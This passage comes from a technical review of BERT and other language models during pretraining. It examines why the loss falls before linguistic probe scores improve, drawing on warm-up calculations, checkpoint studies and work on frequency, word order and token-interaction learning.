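$$\Delta w_t \approx -\eta_t \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat{v}_t}}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\hat{m}_t$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $\hat{v}_t$ is a running average of the squared gradient. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes with that weight. The fraction is close to 1 in size when the gradient keeps pointing the same way, and smaller when it fluctuates. A weight can thus move by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large its gradient, and by roughly the summed rate in total.

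The table compares that limit with the spread of BERT's starting weights, which is 0.02. The comparison is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a result from the lag study. The last column assumes that each update has a random sign, so the updates partly cancel.

| Step | Learning rate | Summed rate | Move in a constant direction, as a share of 0.02 | Move in random directions, as a share of 0.02 |
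|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 25% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 2,500% | 29% |

By step 100, a typical weight has moved by at most 1/400 of the starting spread. The loss can still begin to fall, because each token's score is the sum of 768 products, one for each entry of the final vector. If those entries are about 1 in size and every output weight moves in the helpful direction, the score can shift by about 0.04 at step 100 and by about 4 at step 1,000. A shift of 4 multiplies a token's odds by about 50. If the final vectors share a component, small coordinated changes to the output weights could raise the scores of frequent tokens at every position and lower the loss considerably without any change to the hidden vectors.

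This is not enough to raise a probe's score, which improves only when the hidden vectors separate nouns from verbs, or subjects from objects, better than they did at the start. The helpful changes probably differ from one context to the next, so the weights in the hidden layers may behave more like those in the last column of the table. Those in the last column have moved by less than 1% of the starting spread at step 1,000 but by 29% at step 10,000, and the probe scores rise steeply between those steps.

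If this is right, the lag depends partly on the learning-rate schedule. At a constant learning rate of 0.0001, the summed rate would reach 0.005 after 50 steps instead of 1,000, so the lag would shrink from hundreds of steps to dozens. But the ratio between the onsets could well grow, because the summed rate at step 1,000 is a hundred times that at step 100.

The estimate treats all weights alike and ignores weight decay, which shrinks them by only about 0.5% over the whole warm-up. It also ignores that BERT uses one table for both its starting vectors and its output weights, so changes at the output also affect the first layer.

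A more basic problem is that small weight changes can add up inside the hidden layers just as they do at the output. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, studied a left-to-right model with twelve layers and 768 dimensions, the same as BERT. Early in training, gradients from different examples pointed in similar directions, so a weight update of a given size changed the internal vectors more. Their formula implies that fully aligned gradients change the outputs of a layer this wide about 17 times as much as fully random ones, given their batch of 480 sequences. Without warm-up, the internal vectors changed fast at the start even when they held the relative size of the weight updates fixed. They conclude that the learning rate "does not really control the 'rate of learning'".

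The large shifts in the probes' subspaces after the first 100 steps also seem to contradict the idea that the hidden vectors had barely moved. Noise is one possible explanation. Another is that the vectors moved a long way together. If training adds the same offset to the vectors for "milk" and "bought", the output layer can use it to favour frequent tokens, but a linear probe is no better at telling the two words apart. The calculation shows that the loss could fall with little change in the hidden vectors and that the warm-up could delay the probes, but it can't show that either happened.

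### Steps and tokens

Sentence pairs in the lag study averaged about 52 tokens. The BERT runs in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* use the same batch size, peak learning rate and warm-up, but a fixed sequence length of 512 tokens, so each step covers up to 131,072 tokens. By step 100, such a run can have processed about as much text as the lag study had by step 1,000.

This does not affect a lag measured within one run, because converting steps to tokens multiplies both onsets by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Between runs, the difference is as large as the lag itself. Aligning the loss curve from one of these projects with the probe scores from the other by step could create a tenfold lag or cancel a real one.

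Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem, because the benefit of adding text to a batch changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size, which is the largest batch a model can use without losing efficiency. They trained copies of checkpoints from OLMo, a family of open language models, with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens. They took the critical batch size to be the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller batches. It was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each.

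Below the critical batch size, the loss follows the number of tokens, but above it each extra token helps less and the number of steps matters more. Steps should therefore be the better measure of progress at the very start of training, and tokens the better one later. *PolyPythias* is consistent with this, since its probes improved over the same range of steps as BERT's even though each step had about 150 times as many tokens. But Merrill and colleagues used 2 billion tokens for each measurement, 15 times the text in BERT's first 10,000 steps, so their results are too coarse to show when tokens become the better measure.

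### A run that would measure the lag

A better experiment would save about 20 checkpoints for every tenfold increase in steps, from step 10 to step 40,000, or 72 in all. At each one, the researchers would measure the MLM loss and the data codelength on fixed sets of held-out text, so that both curves had the same kind of scale and spacing. They would choose the end point and the onset shares in advance, and would include tasks that an untrained network does badly on. Training every probe more than once on the same checkpoint would show how much of a change in score or subspace angle is noise.

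Five seeds would be enough for a rough margin of error. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap could estimate it by repeatedly resampling both the seeds and the test examples and recalculating the ratio of the onsets each time. The spread of those ratios would give a range for the lag.

The experiment would also have to vary the learning rate. One set of runs could keep the usual warm-up, another could shorten it to 1,000 steps, and a third could hold the rate at 0.00001 throughout. If the schedule causes the delay, the probes should start to improve at a similar summed learning rate in all three sets. Repeating one set with longer sequences would show whether this onset depends on the number of steps or the number of tokens. A final control would freeze the hidden layers at their random starting values and train only a separate table of output weights. Its loss curve would show how far the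 loss can fall while the hidden vectors stay fixed.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues took about 50 hours to train for 40,000 steps on one A100 graphics processor, and between 10 minutes and an hour to run each probe. At those rates, training the three schedules with five seeds each would take about 750 processor-hours. Probing all their checkpoints once on three tasks would take another 540 to 3,240 processor-hours.

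## What other models show when probed during pretraining

Several teams have probed other models during pretraining, but few could have seen the lag that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found in BERT. Seeing it requires checkpoints from before the probes improve and a loss curve that covers the same steps, but most teams saved their first checkpoint too late or did not report the early fall in loss. Their results are more useful for later in training, when the order reverses and probes of simple grammar stop improving while the loss keeps falling.

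### Checkpoints that start too late

XLM-R is a masked language model for 100 languages. In *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained it and saved 39 checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps up to step 50,000 and one every 50,000 steps after that. BERT's probe scores were still rising steeply at step 5,000, when the first XLM-R checkpoint was saved. But XLM-R's batches are four times as large, so by then it had processed as many sequences as BERT does in 20,000 steps.

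Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022), in *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, probed one of the official MultiBERT runs, whose first trained checkpoint is at step 20,000. Accuracy on word-form tasks, such as telling whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, was already stable by then. They also probed a small T5, a model that fills in missing stretches of text, every 100,000 steps. Its batches held only 32 sequences, so its first checkpoint corresponds to about 12,500 BERT steps, again just past the steep rise. They conclude that both models acquire linguistic information early, but their checkpoints show only the latest step by which this could have happened. Even that evidence is weak for one of their highest-scoring tasks, detecting a person marker, because a classifier trained on shuffled labels did about as well.

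Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues plotted validation loss and probe scores for the same run in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021), but their measurements may be too coarse to show which changed first. They trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT without next-sentence prediction, on about 100 million words of Wikipedia and measured progress in epochs, or passes through the whole corpus. One epoch contains roughly as much text as BERT's first 10,000 steps, so the entire early rise in probe scores could fit inside the first epoch.

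Newer releases also lack early checkpoints. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ettin, a suite of paired models with up to a billion parameters. Each pair has an encoder, which predicts masked tokens from context on both sides as BERT does, and a decoder, which predicts the next token from the text before it. Each model has 236 checkpoints, spaced 8.5 billion tokens apart. The first comes after the learning-rate warm-up has ended, when the model has trained on 64 times as much text as BERT did in its first 10,000 steps.

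The case study in *Seq vs Seq* is about gender bias in pronouns, and no encoder suite released since 2025 appears to have repeated the early measurement. Ettin would make repeating it easier, because Weller and colleagues released the training data in the order the models used it. A team could retrain models on the first few hundred million tokens, save closely spaced checkpoints, and compare masked-token with next-token prediction on the same text.

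### Early checkpoints without an early loss curve

In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT for a million steps and kept about 1,000 checkpoints. ALBERT has only 12 million parameters because all its layers share one set of weights, and it replaces next-sentence prediction with judging whether two consecutive segments are in their original order or swapped. One checkpoint per 1,000 steps could have captured the rise in probe scores but would have missed the first few hundred steps, when BERT's losses fell while its probe scores barely changed. The paper plots only the total loss, so we can't tell when each task's loss fell.

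In linear probes on single layers, scores for parts of speech and for constituents (phrases such as "a gallon of milk") rose quickly during the first 100,000 steps and then stayed flat apart from fluctuations. Scores for semantic roles, which record who did what to whom, peaked near step 150,000 and then declined slightly. BERT and ELECTRA, which learns to spot replaced tokens, showed a similar rise and plateau.

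Chiang and colleagues also split masked-token accuracy by part of speech, a category that probes use too. ALBERT learned to predict function words such as determiners and prepositions before nouns and names. Frequency explains part of this order. The tokens ranked 50th to 99th by frequency were learned first, but there was no clear difference between tokens ranked around 300 and around 1,550. Much of the early fall in the loss may therefore come from function words, although the measurements were 5,000 steps apart, too far to show how the fall began.

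Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) came closer to repeating the BERT measurement in *Probing Across Time*. They retrained RoBERTa for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps, plus roughly a dozen more within the first 12,800, for a total of about 62. They recorded how much training the model needed to reach 97% of its best score on each group of tests.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Training needed for 97% of the best score |
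|---|---|---|
| Linguistic, linear probes | Tagging "stock" as a noun | 20% |
| Linguistic, BLiMP pairs | Preferring "that chair" to "that chairs" | 36% |
| Factual and commonsense | Choosing "shampoo" as the thing to bathe a dog with | More than half, for most tests |
| Reasoning | Deciding whether a chicken never or always has horns | Many tests show little or no learning |

The reasoning results were erratic. RoBERTa did no better than chance at comparing the sizes of objects, and on the "always or never" test the untrained network scored highest. The order of learning stayed much the same when Liu and colleagues trained the model only on Wikipedia, only on news or only on stories.

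These percentages show only when probes approach their best scores. A probe that reaches 97% of its best score by step 200,000 could have begun to improve at step 500 or step 5,000. Liu and colleagues had the early checkpoints but did not publish the early loss.

RoBERTa's public checkpoints could help test whether the learning rate causes the lag. Its warm-up lasted 10,000 steps, like BERT's, but its peak learning rate was five times as high. During warm-up, the summed learning rate grows with the square of the step number, so RoBERTa would reach the same sum about 2.2 times sooner. If that sum determines when probes improve, and they start improving at step 1,000 in BERT, they should start at about step 450 in RoBERTa. Researchers could compute both the loss and the probe scores from the saved weights, though a dozen checkpoints may be too few to detect such a small shift. RoBERTa's longer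 sequences would also complicate the comparison.

### Grammar levels off while the loss keeps falling

The clearest evidence of the reverse pattern comes from XLM-R, because Blevins and colleagues measured its masked-token loss separately in 94 languages. They divided the loss by the number of characters to account for differences in token length. The loss kept falling in every language throughout training. But probes that predict which words have a direct grammatical link had reached at least 98% of their best accuracy by step 20,000 of 1.5 million in every language tested. In some languages, probe scores later declined.

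In the Wikipedia-trained RoBERTa, probes for parts of speech and sentence structure were near their peak after 30 to 60 epochs, while those for named entities and semantic roles kept improving. Nikoulina and colleagues used the best checkpoint, from around epoch 450, as their reference, so the validation loss was probably still falling long after the syntax probes had levelled off.

Without its loss curve, the larger RoBERTa run neither supports nor contradicts the pattern. Liu and colleagues mention that training and validation loss began to flatten at 50,000 steps in a pilot run, well before the linguistic probes reached the 97% mark, but the loss could still have been falling after that.

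The early lag and the late plateau are compatible. The loss can start falling as the model makes easy gains that require little grammar. After the grammar probes stop improving, it can keep falling as the model learns names, facts and how to use longer contexts.

Tests of factual knowledge show some of what the later training adds. RoBERTa steadily improved at several of them, but ALBERT gained some facts and lost others. Of four ALBERT checkpoints that Chiang and colleagues compared, only the one at step 200,000 correctly completed a sentence about what Hamburg airport is named after. They infer that a model's knowledge depends partly on the text it has processed recently. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies to the choice of tests, because RoBERTa's score on the facts used to test ALBERT also levelled off quickly.

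Gains in fine-tuned performance also shrink as pretraining continues. ALBERT averaged 80.23 on GLUE, a collection of English sentence-understanding tasks, when fine-tuned from step 250,000, and 81.50 when fine-tuned from the end of pretraining, so the last three quarters of pretraining added only 1.27 points. The gain was larger on two of the tasks with large training sets, one testing inference and the other testing whether a passage answers a question.

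XLM-R's abilities developed at very different times as a single loss fell. To measure cross-lingual transfer, Blevins and colleagues trained a probe on one language and tested it on another. The average language pair reached 98% of its best score at step 115,000 for predicting grammatical links, 200,000 for parts of speech, 209,000 for naming the type of link and 274,000 for inference. Within a single language, predicting the links took no more than 20,000 steps. The order also varied between pairs, and only about 21% followed the expected sequence from simpler to more complex tasks.

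Some probe scores may decline because of which layer researchers probe. Most of the XLM-R probes used only the final layer. When Blevins and colleagues tried other layers for a few languages, the best one beat the final layer by an average of 7.6 points for types of grammatical link and 2.9 points for inference. The best layer also shifted lower in the network during training. ALBERT's declining scores on semantic roles could have a similar cause, because Chiang and colleagues probed each layer separately instead of blending them.

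Raw accuracy can also mislead. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed two decoders with about seven billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Pythia, for a word's dictionary form at different points in training. Accuracy was higher at early checkpoints than at the end, but in OLMo-2, selectivity, the amount by which a probe beats one trained on random labels, rose with training. The early probes seem to have benefited more from vectors that made individual words easy to memorise, so their higher accuracy does not mean that the network represented linguistic categories better early in training.

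### Earlier measurements in left-to-right models

Pythia is a family of decoders with checkpoints from the first step onwards, which makes it the best public substitute for the missing encoder data. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that the loss of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. If the model began by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, its starting loss was near 10.8, and 87% of the fall over the first 10,000 steps happened in the first 1,000.

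*PolyPythias* found that most of the improvement in linear probes of this family came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Together, the two results suggest that the loss falls before the probes improve in decoders too, and by more than a small difference at the onset. They are not a direct replication, because the measurements come from separate studies and the loss figures begin only at step 1,000.

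An ability can get worse while the loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* tested a model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should find "Mary" more probable than "John". Accuracy dipped below chance and then recovered between steps 1,000 and 5,000, although the loss fell at every checkpoint measured. The proposed explanation is that the model learns to copy a repeated name before it learns to suppress it.

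Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for a more direct connection between the loss and the probes. They used 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, from step 1 to step 143,000. At each one they calculated the loss gradient with respect to the hidden vectors, which gives the directions in which a small change to a vector would affect the loss most. They then measured how much of this gradient lay in the subspace that a probe uses:

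$$\text{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}, \qquad \text{CE} = \text{OE}_{\text{real}} - \text{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of the squared gradient inside the subspace, $k$ is the number of directions in the subspace, and $d$ is the length of the hidden vector. A random subspace would capture about $k/d$ of the squared gradient, or 0.8% for 16 directions out of 2,048. If a part-of-speech subspace captured 3.1%, its optimization engagement (OE) would be 2. If a control probe with random labels captured 1.6%, its OE would be 1. The difference between the two OEs, called concept energy, would also be 1.

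Concept energy stayed near zero for the first 32 steps, except in probes of word and word-pair frequency, where it began to rise at step 16. For grammar and word meaning, it mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. The first clear peak came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of 12 tasks in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. Improving a prediction therefore seems to depend on grammatical directions before linear probes make their fastest gains.

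The near-zero values at the start are less informative than the later peaks because Wang and colleagues defined each subspace with a probe trained at the same checkpoint. When the probe could barely find a property, the subspace for that property was largely arbitrary. Comparing a peak with a steepest rise is also awkward because a peak comes after the energy curve's own steepest rise. This makes the test stricter, but choosing the earliest of several peaks makes it more lenient. The study did not compare either event with when the loss began to fall.

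The type of grammar test can change when a probe begins to succeed by a large factor. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. A sentiment probe began to succeed at step 2,000 and a syntax probe at step 6,000, after roughly 13 billion tokens. The syntax probe had to distinguish "She handed the finished report" from "She handed finished the report" using the average of the hidden vectors in each sentence. Unlike in part-of-speech tagging, knowing which words were present did not help. The syntax set had only 210 pairs, so a shortage of examples for training the probe may have delayed its success.

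Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether representations keep changing after probe accuracy levels off, by adding noise to the hidden vectors until the probe failed. The amount of noise needed kept changing, but correcting for the size of the vectors removed most of this effect. Codelength, which kept shrinking in BERT after part-of-speech F1 levelled off, is stronger evidence of continued change.

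### Features that change behind a stable score

Crosscoders show these later changes in more detail. A crosscoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden vectors from several checkpoints as combinations of a few features from one shared list, so researchers can tell whether a feature at one checkpoint is still there at another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied the method to the middle layer of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three decoders with about a billion parameters each.

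Bayazit and colleagues first measured subject–verb agreement on BLiMP. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens (about step 64) to above 90% at 4 billion tokens (about step 2,000). Some agreement with irregular plurals emerged at around a billion tokens, earlier than agreement across a distracting clause. They did not plot the loss beside these scores, so the size of any lag between them is unknown.

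They then estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if they set a feature to zero. Dividing a feature's effect at one checkpoint by its total effect across all three gives that checkpoint's share:

$$r_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

where $\text{IE}_i^{c}$ is the estimated effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. The table gives four examples from Pythia.

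| Text that activates the feature | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but the features behind it did. Early features often responded to particular words or fragments, and more general grammatical categories became important later. A network can therefore keep reorganising its grammar after its score levels off. The trend towards abstraction is less certain than the change itself, because people labelled the features by hand and found those from early checkpoints harder to interpret.

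In BLOOM, features for separate languages gradually merged. The checkpoints at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens had similar accuracy on agreement, but the later one shared many more of its important features across languages, especially languages written in Latin script. This could help explain why cross-lingual transfer in XLM-R kept developing after most within-language grammar probes had levelled off, although the two models differ in design and training task.

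### Which studies could have detected the lag

The table lists the first trained checkpoint in each study, or the earliest one used in the analysis.

| Model and study | Training objective | First checkpoint | Timing of probe or test results | Could it detect the lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, Chiang and colleagues | Masked tokens and sentence order | Step 1,000 | Parts of speech and constituents flat after 100,000; semantic roles peak near 150,000 | Only in part; misses the first 1,000 steps |
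| RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues | Masked tokens | Within the first 12,800 steps | Linguistic probes at 97% of their best by 200,000 | Possibly, but no early loss curve |
| XLM-R, Blevins and colleagues | Masked tokens, 100 languages | Step 5,000 | Grammatical links by 20,000 within a language; transfer at 115,000–274,000 on average | No |
| MultiBERT, Voloshina and colleagues | Masked tokens and next sentence | Step 20,000 | Word-form tasks already stable | No |
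| Small T5, Voloshina and colleagues | Missing stretches of text | Step 100,000 | Gains end at 500,000–600,000 | No |
| RoBERTa on Wikipedia, Nikoulina and colleagues | Masked tokens | One epoch at the earliest | Syntax near its peak at 30–60 epochs | No |
| Ettin, Weller and colleagues | Masked tokens or next token | 8.5 billion tokens | No linguistic probes over time | No |
| Pythia, Wang and colleagues | Next token | Step 1 | Steepest rise usually follows the first peak in concept energy | Yes, but no comparison with the loss curve |
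| Pythia, Bayazit and colleagues | Next token | 128 million tokens | Agreement rises from chance to above 90% by 4 billion | Possibly, but no loss curve |
| OLMo-2, Reblitz-Richardson | Next token | Step 1,000 | Sentiment from 2,000; syntax from 6,000 | Only in part; no loss curve |

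## What a model has learned when its loss first falls

Much of the early fall in BERT's masked-language loss can come from learning how common each token is and which words tend to occur in the same passage. Neither requires grammar. Predictions that depend on word order improve later, and those that depend on combinations of many words keep improving longest. The evidence for this sequence comes from studies of several different models, and the evidence connecting the losses to the probes is much weaker.

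### Token frequencies

A network that ignores the surrounding text does best by giving each token a probability equal to its share of the corpus. These shares make up the unigram distribution. If token $v$ has share $u(v)$ and the network gives it probability $q(v)$ at every gap, the average loss is

$$-\sum_v u(v)\ln q(v) = H(u) + \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

Here $H(u)$ is the entropy of the unigram distribution, which depends only on the corpus. The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from $u$ and is zero when the two match. The loss can therefore fall from 10.33 nats to $H(u)$ without the model using any context.

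The loss on some tokens rises while the average falls. If "the" makes up 5% of the corpus, predicting the unigram distribution lowers its loss from 10.33 nats to 3.0 but raises the loss on a token that appears once in a million to 13.8. The average still falls because rare tokens are seldom the masked token.

Frequencies also give the most consistent training signal. Averaged over a batch, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's output score is $q(v) - \hat{u}(v)$, where $\hat{u}(v)$ is the token's share of the correct answers in that batch. In one of the lag study's batches, "the" would be the answer for about 95 of the roughly 1,900 masked tokens, so almost every update raises its score. The same batch may contain no example of "milk" after "gallon of". This consistency matters most at the start of the warm-up, when updates are small and have little effect unless they point the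 same way.

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, tested whether real models pass through a unigram stage. They trained BERT, the left-to-right model GPT-2 and two LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. At 208 checkpoints, they measured how far each model's predictions were from a uniform distribution, from the unigram distribution and from the correct tokens. All four models moved towards the unigram distribution early in training and then away from it. Any improving model might move somewhat closer to the unigram distribution because common tokens are often correct, but that would not explain why these models later moved away while their loss kept falling.

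The pattern was clearest in the LSTMs. As the arithmetic for rare tokens implies, one of them became worse than chance at predicting "lollipop" before it improved.

Frequency also largely determined the order in which the models learned individual words. Chang and Bergen counted a word as learned once its loss fell halfway from chance to its lowest value. Across 611 words from a checklist of children's early vocabulary, frequency alone explained more than 90% of the variation in when each model learned them. Once the analysis accounted for frequency, length and a few other properties, whether a word was a noun, a verb or a function word made no significant difference to when BERT learned it. This strengthens the case that ALBERT learned function words early mainly because they are common.

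A later study gives a clearer timetable, though only for left-to-right models. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2-sized networks and had them continue short passages. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. That figure exaggerates how narrow the predictions were, because the sampling method favoured likely tokens so strongly that a token with twice the probability of another appeared about ten times as often. The models' token-by-token losses, which do not depend on the sampling method, most closely resembled those of a unigram predictor at around step 1,000.

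If BERT follows a similar course, learning token frequencies would take up most of the time between step 100, when its losses start to fall, and step 1,000, when its probe scores start to rise steeply. The predictions of the five GPT-2 runs were also most alike at almost the same point that they best matched the unigram distribution. So networks with different random weights can make nearly the same predictions early on, even if they encode linguistic information along different directions, as the BERTs in the lag study do.

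### Supplying the frequencies in advance

Since researchers can count tokens before training, a network does not have to learn frequencies from scratch. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, wrote them into the output layer of translation models. That layer computes

$$p(v \mid c) = \frac{e^{W_v \cdot h(c) + b_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{W_{v'} \cdot h(c) + b_{v'}}}$$

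where $h(c)$ is the final hidden vector for context $c$, $W_v$ contains the output weights for token $v$, and $b_v$ is a bias, a number added to the token's score in every context. Setting $b_v = \ln u(v)$ multiplies the contextual part of the prediction by the token's frequency. If the contextual scores start out nearly equal, the model's first predictions are close to the unigram distribution.

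Meister and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human ones. Over the first 20,000 updates, quality was better with this bias than with the usual starting values on five of six datasets. Final quality was also as good or better on five of the six. This is some evidence that learning frequencies delays other learning, but they tested only translation, and the new starting values could have helped in other ways.

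They expected ordinary models to store token frequencies in the bias, but the bias hardly moved from its starting values. When they removed it, the models still gave common tokens higher probabilities, so the frequencies must have been in the other weights. This fits the warm-up estimate, in which small changes to a token's hundreds of output weights add up, whereas its bias is a single number. With these weights, a model can reach the unigram loss even if its hidden vector is the same in every context.

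Learning token frequencies may be a crude first step, but steering the models away from the unigram distribution early in training did not improve their final performance either, and sometimes made it worse.

### Words without their order

Attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens in BERT, does not by itself account for their order. BERT can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" only because each token's starting vector includes a position embedding, a learned vector for the token's place in the sequence. In *DecBERT*, Luo, Xi and colleagues (2022) trained one 12-layer BERT with position embeddings and another without, both using only masked-token prediction.

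Without position embeddings, BERT is a bag-of-words predictor. It can use the presence of "store" and "bought" to make "milk" more likely, but it has no information about where any word was. Every mask symbol starts with the same vector and draws on the same surrounding words, so the model gives identical predictions for the gaps in "the man ___ to the store" and "a gallon ___ milk" when both are in one sequence.

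The normal BERT's loss fell during the first 1,000 steps, stayed on a plateau until about step 8,000, dropped sharply until step 10,000 and then declined slowly. For about the first 8,000 steps, it was almost the same as the loss of the BERT without positions, which had no access to word order. When the normal BERT's loss dropped sharply, the other model's loss began to level off.

The final results on held-out text show how much each network could reduce the loss. The loss in nats is the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

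| Predictor | Perplexity | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess over 50,000 tokens | 50,000 | 10.82 |
| BERT without position embeddings | 353.97 | 5.87 |
| BERT with position embeddings | 4.28 | 1.45 |

The share of the total fall that needs no word order is

$$\frac{10.82 - 5.87}{10.82 - 1.45} = \frac{4.95}{9.37} \approx 53\%$$

About half of the fall in loss is possible without word order. The exact share depends on the vocabulary, which affects the starting loss. Luo and colleagues say they used RoBERTa's tokenizer, which has about 50,000 entries, and the size of another English model in their study fits that number. With the standard BERT vocabulary of 30,522 entries, the share would be 50%.

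This half includes the gain from word frequencies as well as the gain from word presence, and we can't separate the two using only the two perplexities. We could separate them by calculating the entropy of the corpus's unigram distribution. The perplexities also come from the end of training, so the loss on the plateau may have been somewhat above 5.87.

Some of the fall may come from the network copying its input, which requires no context. When a position selected for prediction shows an ordinary token instead of the mask symbol, that token is correct about half the time. Giving it a probability of one half, rather than ignoring it, reduces the average loss over all selected positions by about half a nat.

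Two variations support the idea that the plateau ends when BERT learns to use positions. In the first, Luo and colleagues changed the first two layers so that each token could draw on only one side of its context, which reveals token order without position embeddings. This shortened the plateau from about 7,000 steps to 3,000. In the second, they replaced the learned position embeddings with fixed sine and cosine waves. The plateau disappeared, although the loss ended up higher than with learned embeddings. The learning rate may have influenced the timing of the sharp drop in the original run, which ended just as the warm-up did. But it can't be the only cause, because the one-sided layers shortened the plateau under the same warm-up.

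The plateau may occur only in models like BERT. A left-to-right model can infer word order because each token can't draw on later ones, and Luo and colleagues found that removing position embeddings from one such model raised its perplexity only from 23.37 to 23.52. These models may therefore start using word order much sooner, which is another reason not to assume that BERT follows the same timetable.

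### From neighbouring words to longer contexts

Learning to use order seems to begin with nearby words. After the unigram stage, the models that Chang and Bergen trained moved towards bigram predictions, which depend only on adjacent tokens. For BERT, they combined the neighbours on both sides:

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})\,P(w_{i+1} \mid w_i)$$

The bigram predictor fills the gap in "gallon ___ milk" by multiplying the probability of "of" after "gallon" by the probability of "milk" after "of". BERT's predictions began to move away from the unigram distribution, then came closest to the bigram predictions, and later moved away from those too. In the GPT-2 runs, Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to longer sequences. Resemblance peaked first for sequences of two tokens, then three, four and five.

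These comparisons show that a model's predictions resemble those of a simple predictor, but not which words the model uses. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, tested this more directly by hiding parts of the context. For a window of $n$ tokens centred on position $i$, they defined

$$M_{\text{robust}} = \mathrm{TV}\big(p_i^{\text{full}},\, p_i^{\text{window hidden}}\big), \qquad M_{\text{close}} = \mathrm{TV}\big(p_i^{\text{full}},\, p_i^{\text{window only}}\big)$$

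The prediction $p_i^{\text{full}}$ uses everything except the masked token. Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If hiding "gallon" and "milk" lowered the probability of "of" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raised the probabilities of other tokens, $M_{\text{robust}}$ would be 0.6. A high value means the prediction depends heavily on nearby words.

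Panigrahi and colleagues trained a 12-layer BERT on Wikipedia and books and saw three phases in its loss: a slow start, a rapid drop and a long, slow decline. The model's dependence on nearby words peaked around the middle of the rapid drop and then decreased. This fits the DecBERT result if the loss drops in both studies because BERT is learning to use the order of nearby words. It would then learn to use more distant words later.

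They ran the same test on a small BERT trained on an artificial language, and also report $M_{\text{close}}$ for that model. Both measures fell after the middle of the drop, which they interpret as a move to longer contexts. The fall in $M_{\text{robust}}$ supports this, since the model could increasingly do without the nearby tokens. But a fall in $M_{\text{close}}$ means the window alone gave nearly the same prediction as the full text. Together, these results suggest that the model became able to predict from either nearby or distant tokens, rather than switching from one to the other.

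### Interactions among many tokens

A prediction can be complex because it depends on a combination of tokens, as well as because it depends on distant ones. In a pairwise model, each visible token adds to or subtracts from the score of a missing token independently of the others. Such a model can learn that "hot" and "dog" each make "mustard" somewhat more likely, but not that they do so far more strongly together, because that requires a three-token interaction.

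Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built test sets that limit how many tokens can interact. They used a simplified network in which the attention between two positions doesn't depend on the words there, and they squared the values passed between its layers. Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together, so each extra layer allows interactions among more tokens. With $n$ layers, an interaction can involve at most $2^{n-1}+1$ tokens, so the limits for two, four and six layers are 3, 9 and 33 tokens.

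They trained these limited networks on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and used each one to rewrite 620 test passages. The rewriting program masked a token, drew a replacement from the network's predictions, and accepted or rejected it according to a score for the whole passage. Twenty passes through every passage produced a "clone" of the dataset with mostly low-order structure. The three-token clone contains text such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

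Finally, they trained an ordinary four-layer BERT on the original stories and measured its loss on each clone.

| Test set | When BERT's loss on it largely stopped improving |
|---|---|
| Interactions of up to 3 tokens | About step 10,000 |
| Interactions of up to 9 tokens | About step 30,000 |
| Interactions of up to 33 tokens | Still improving at step 100,000 |
| Text rewritten by an ordinary BERT | Still improving at step 100,000 |

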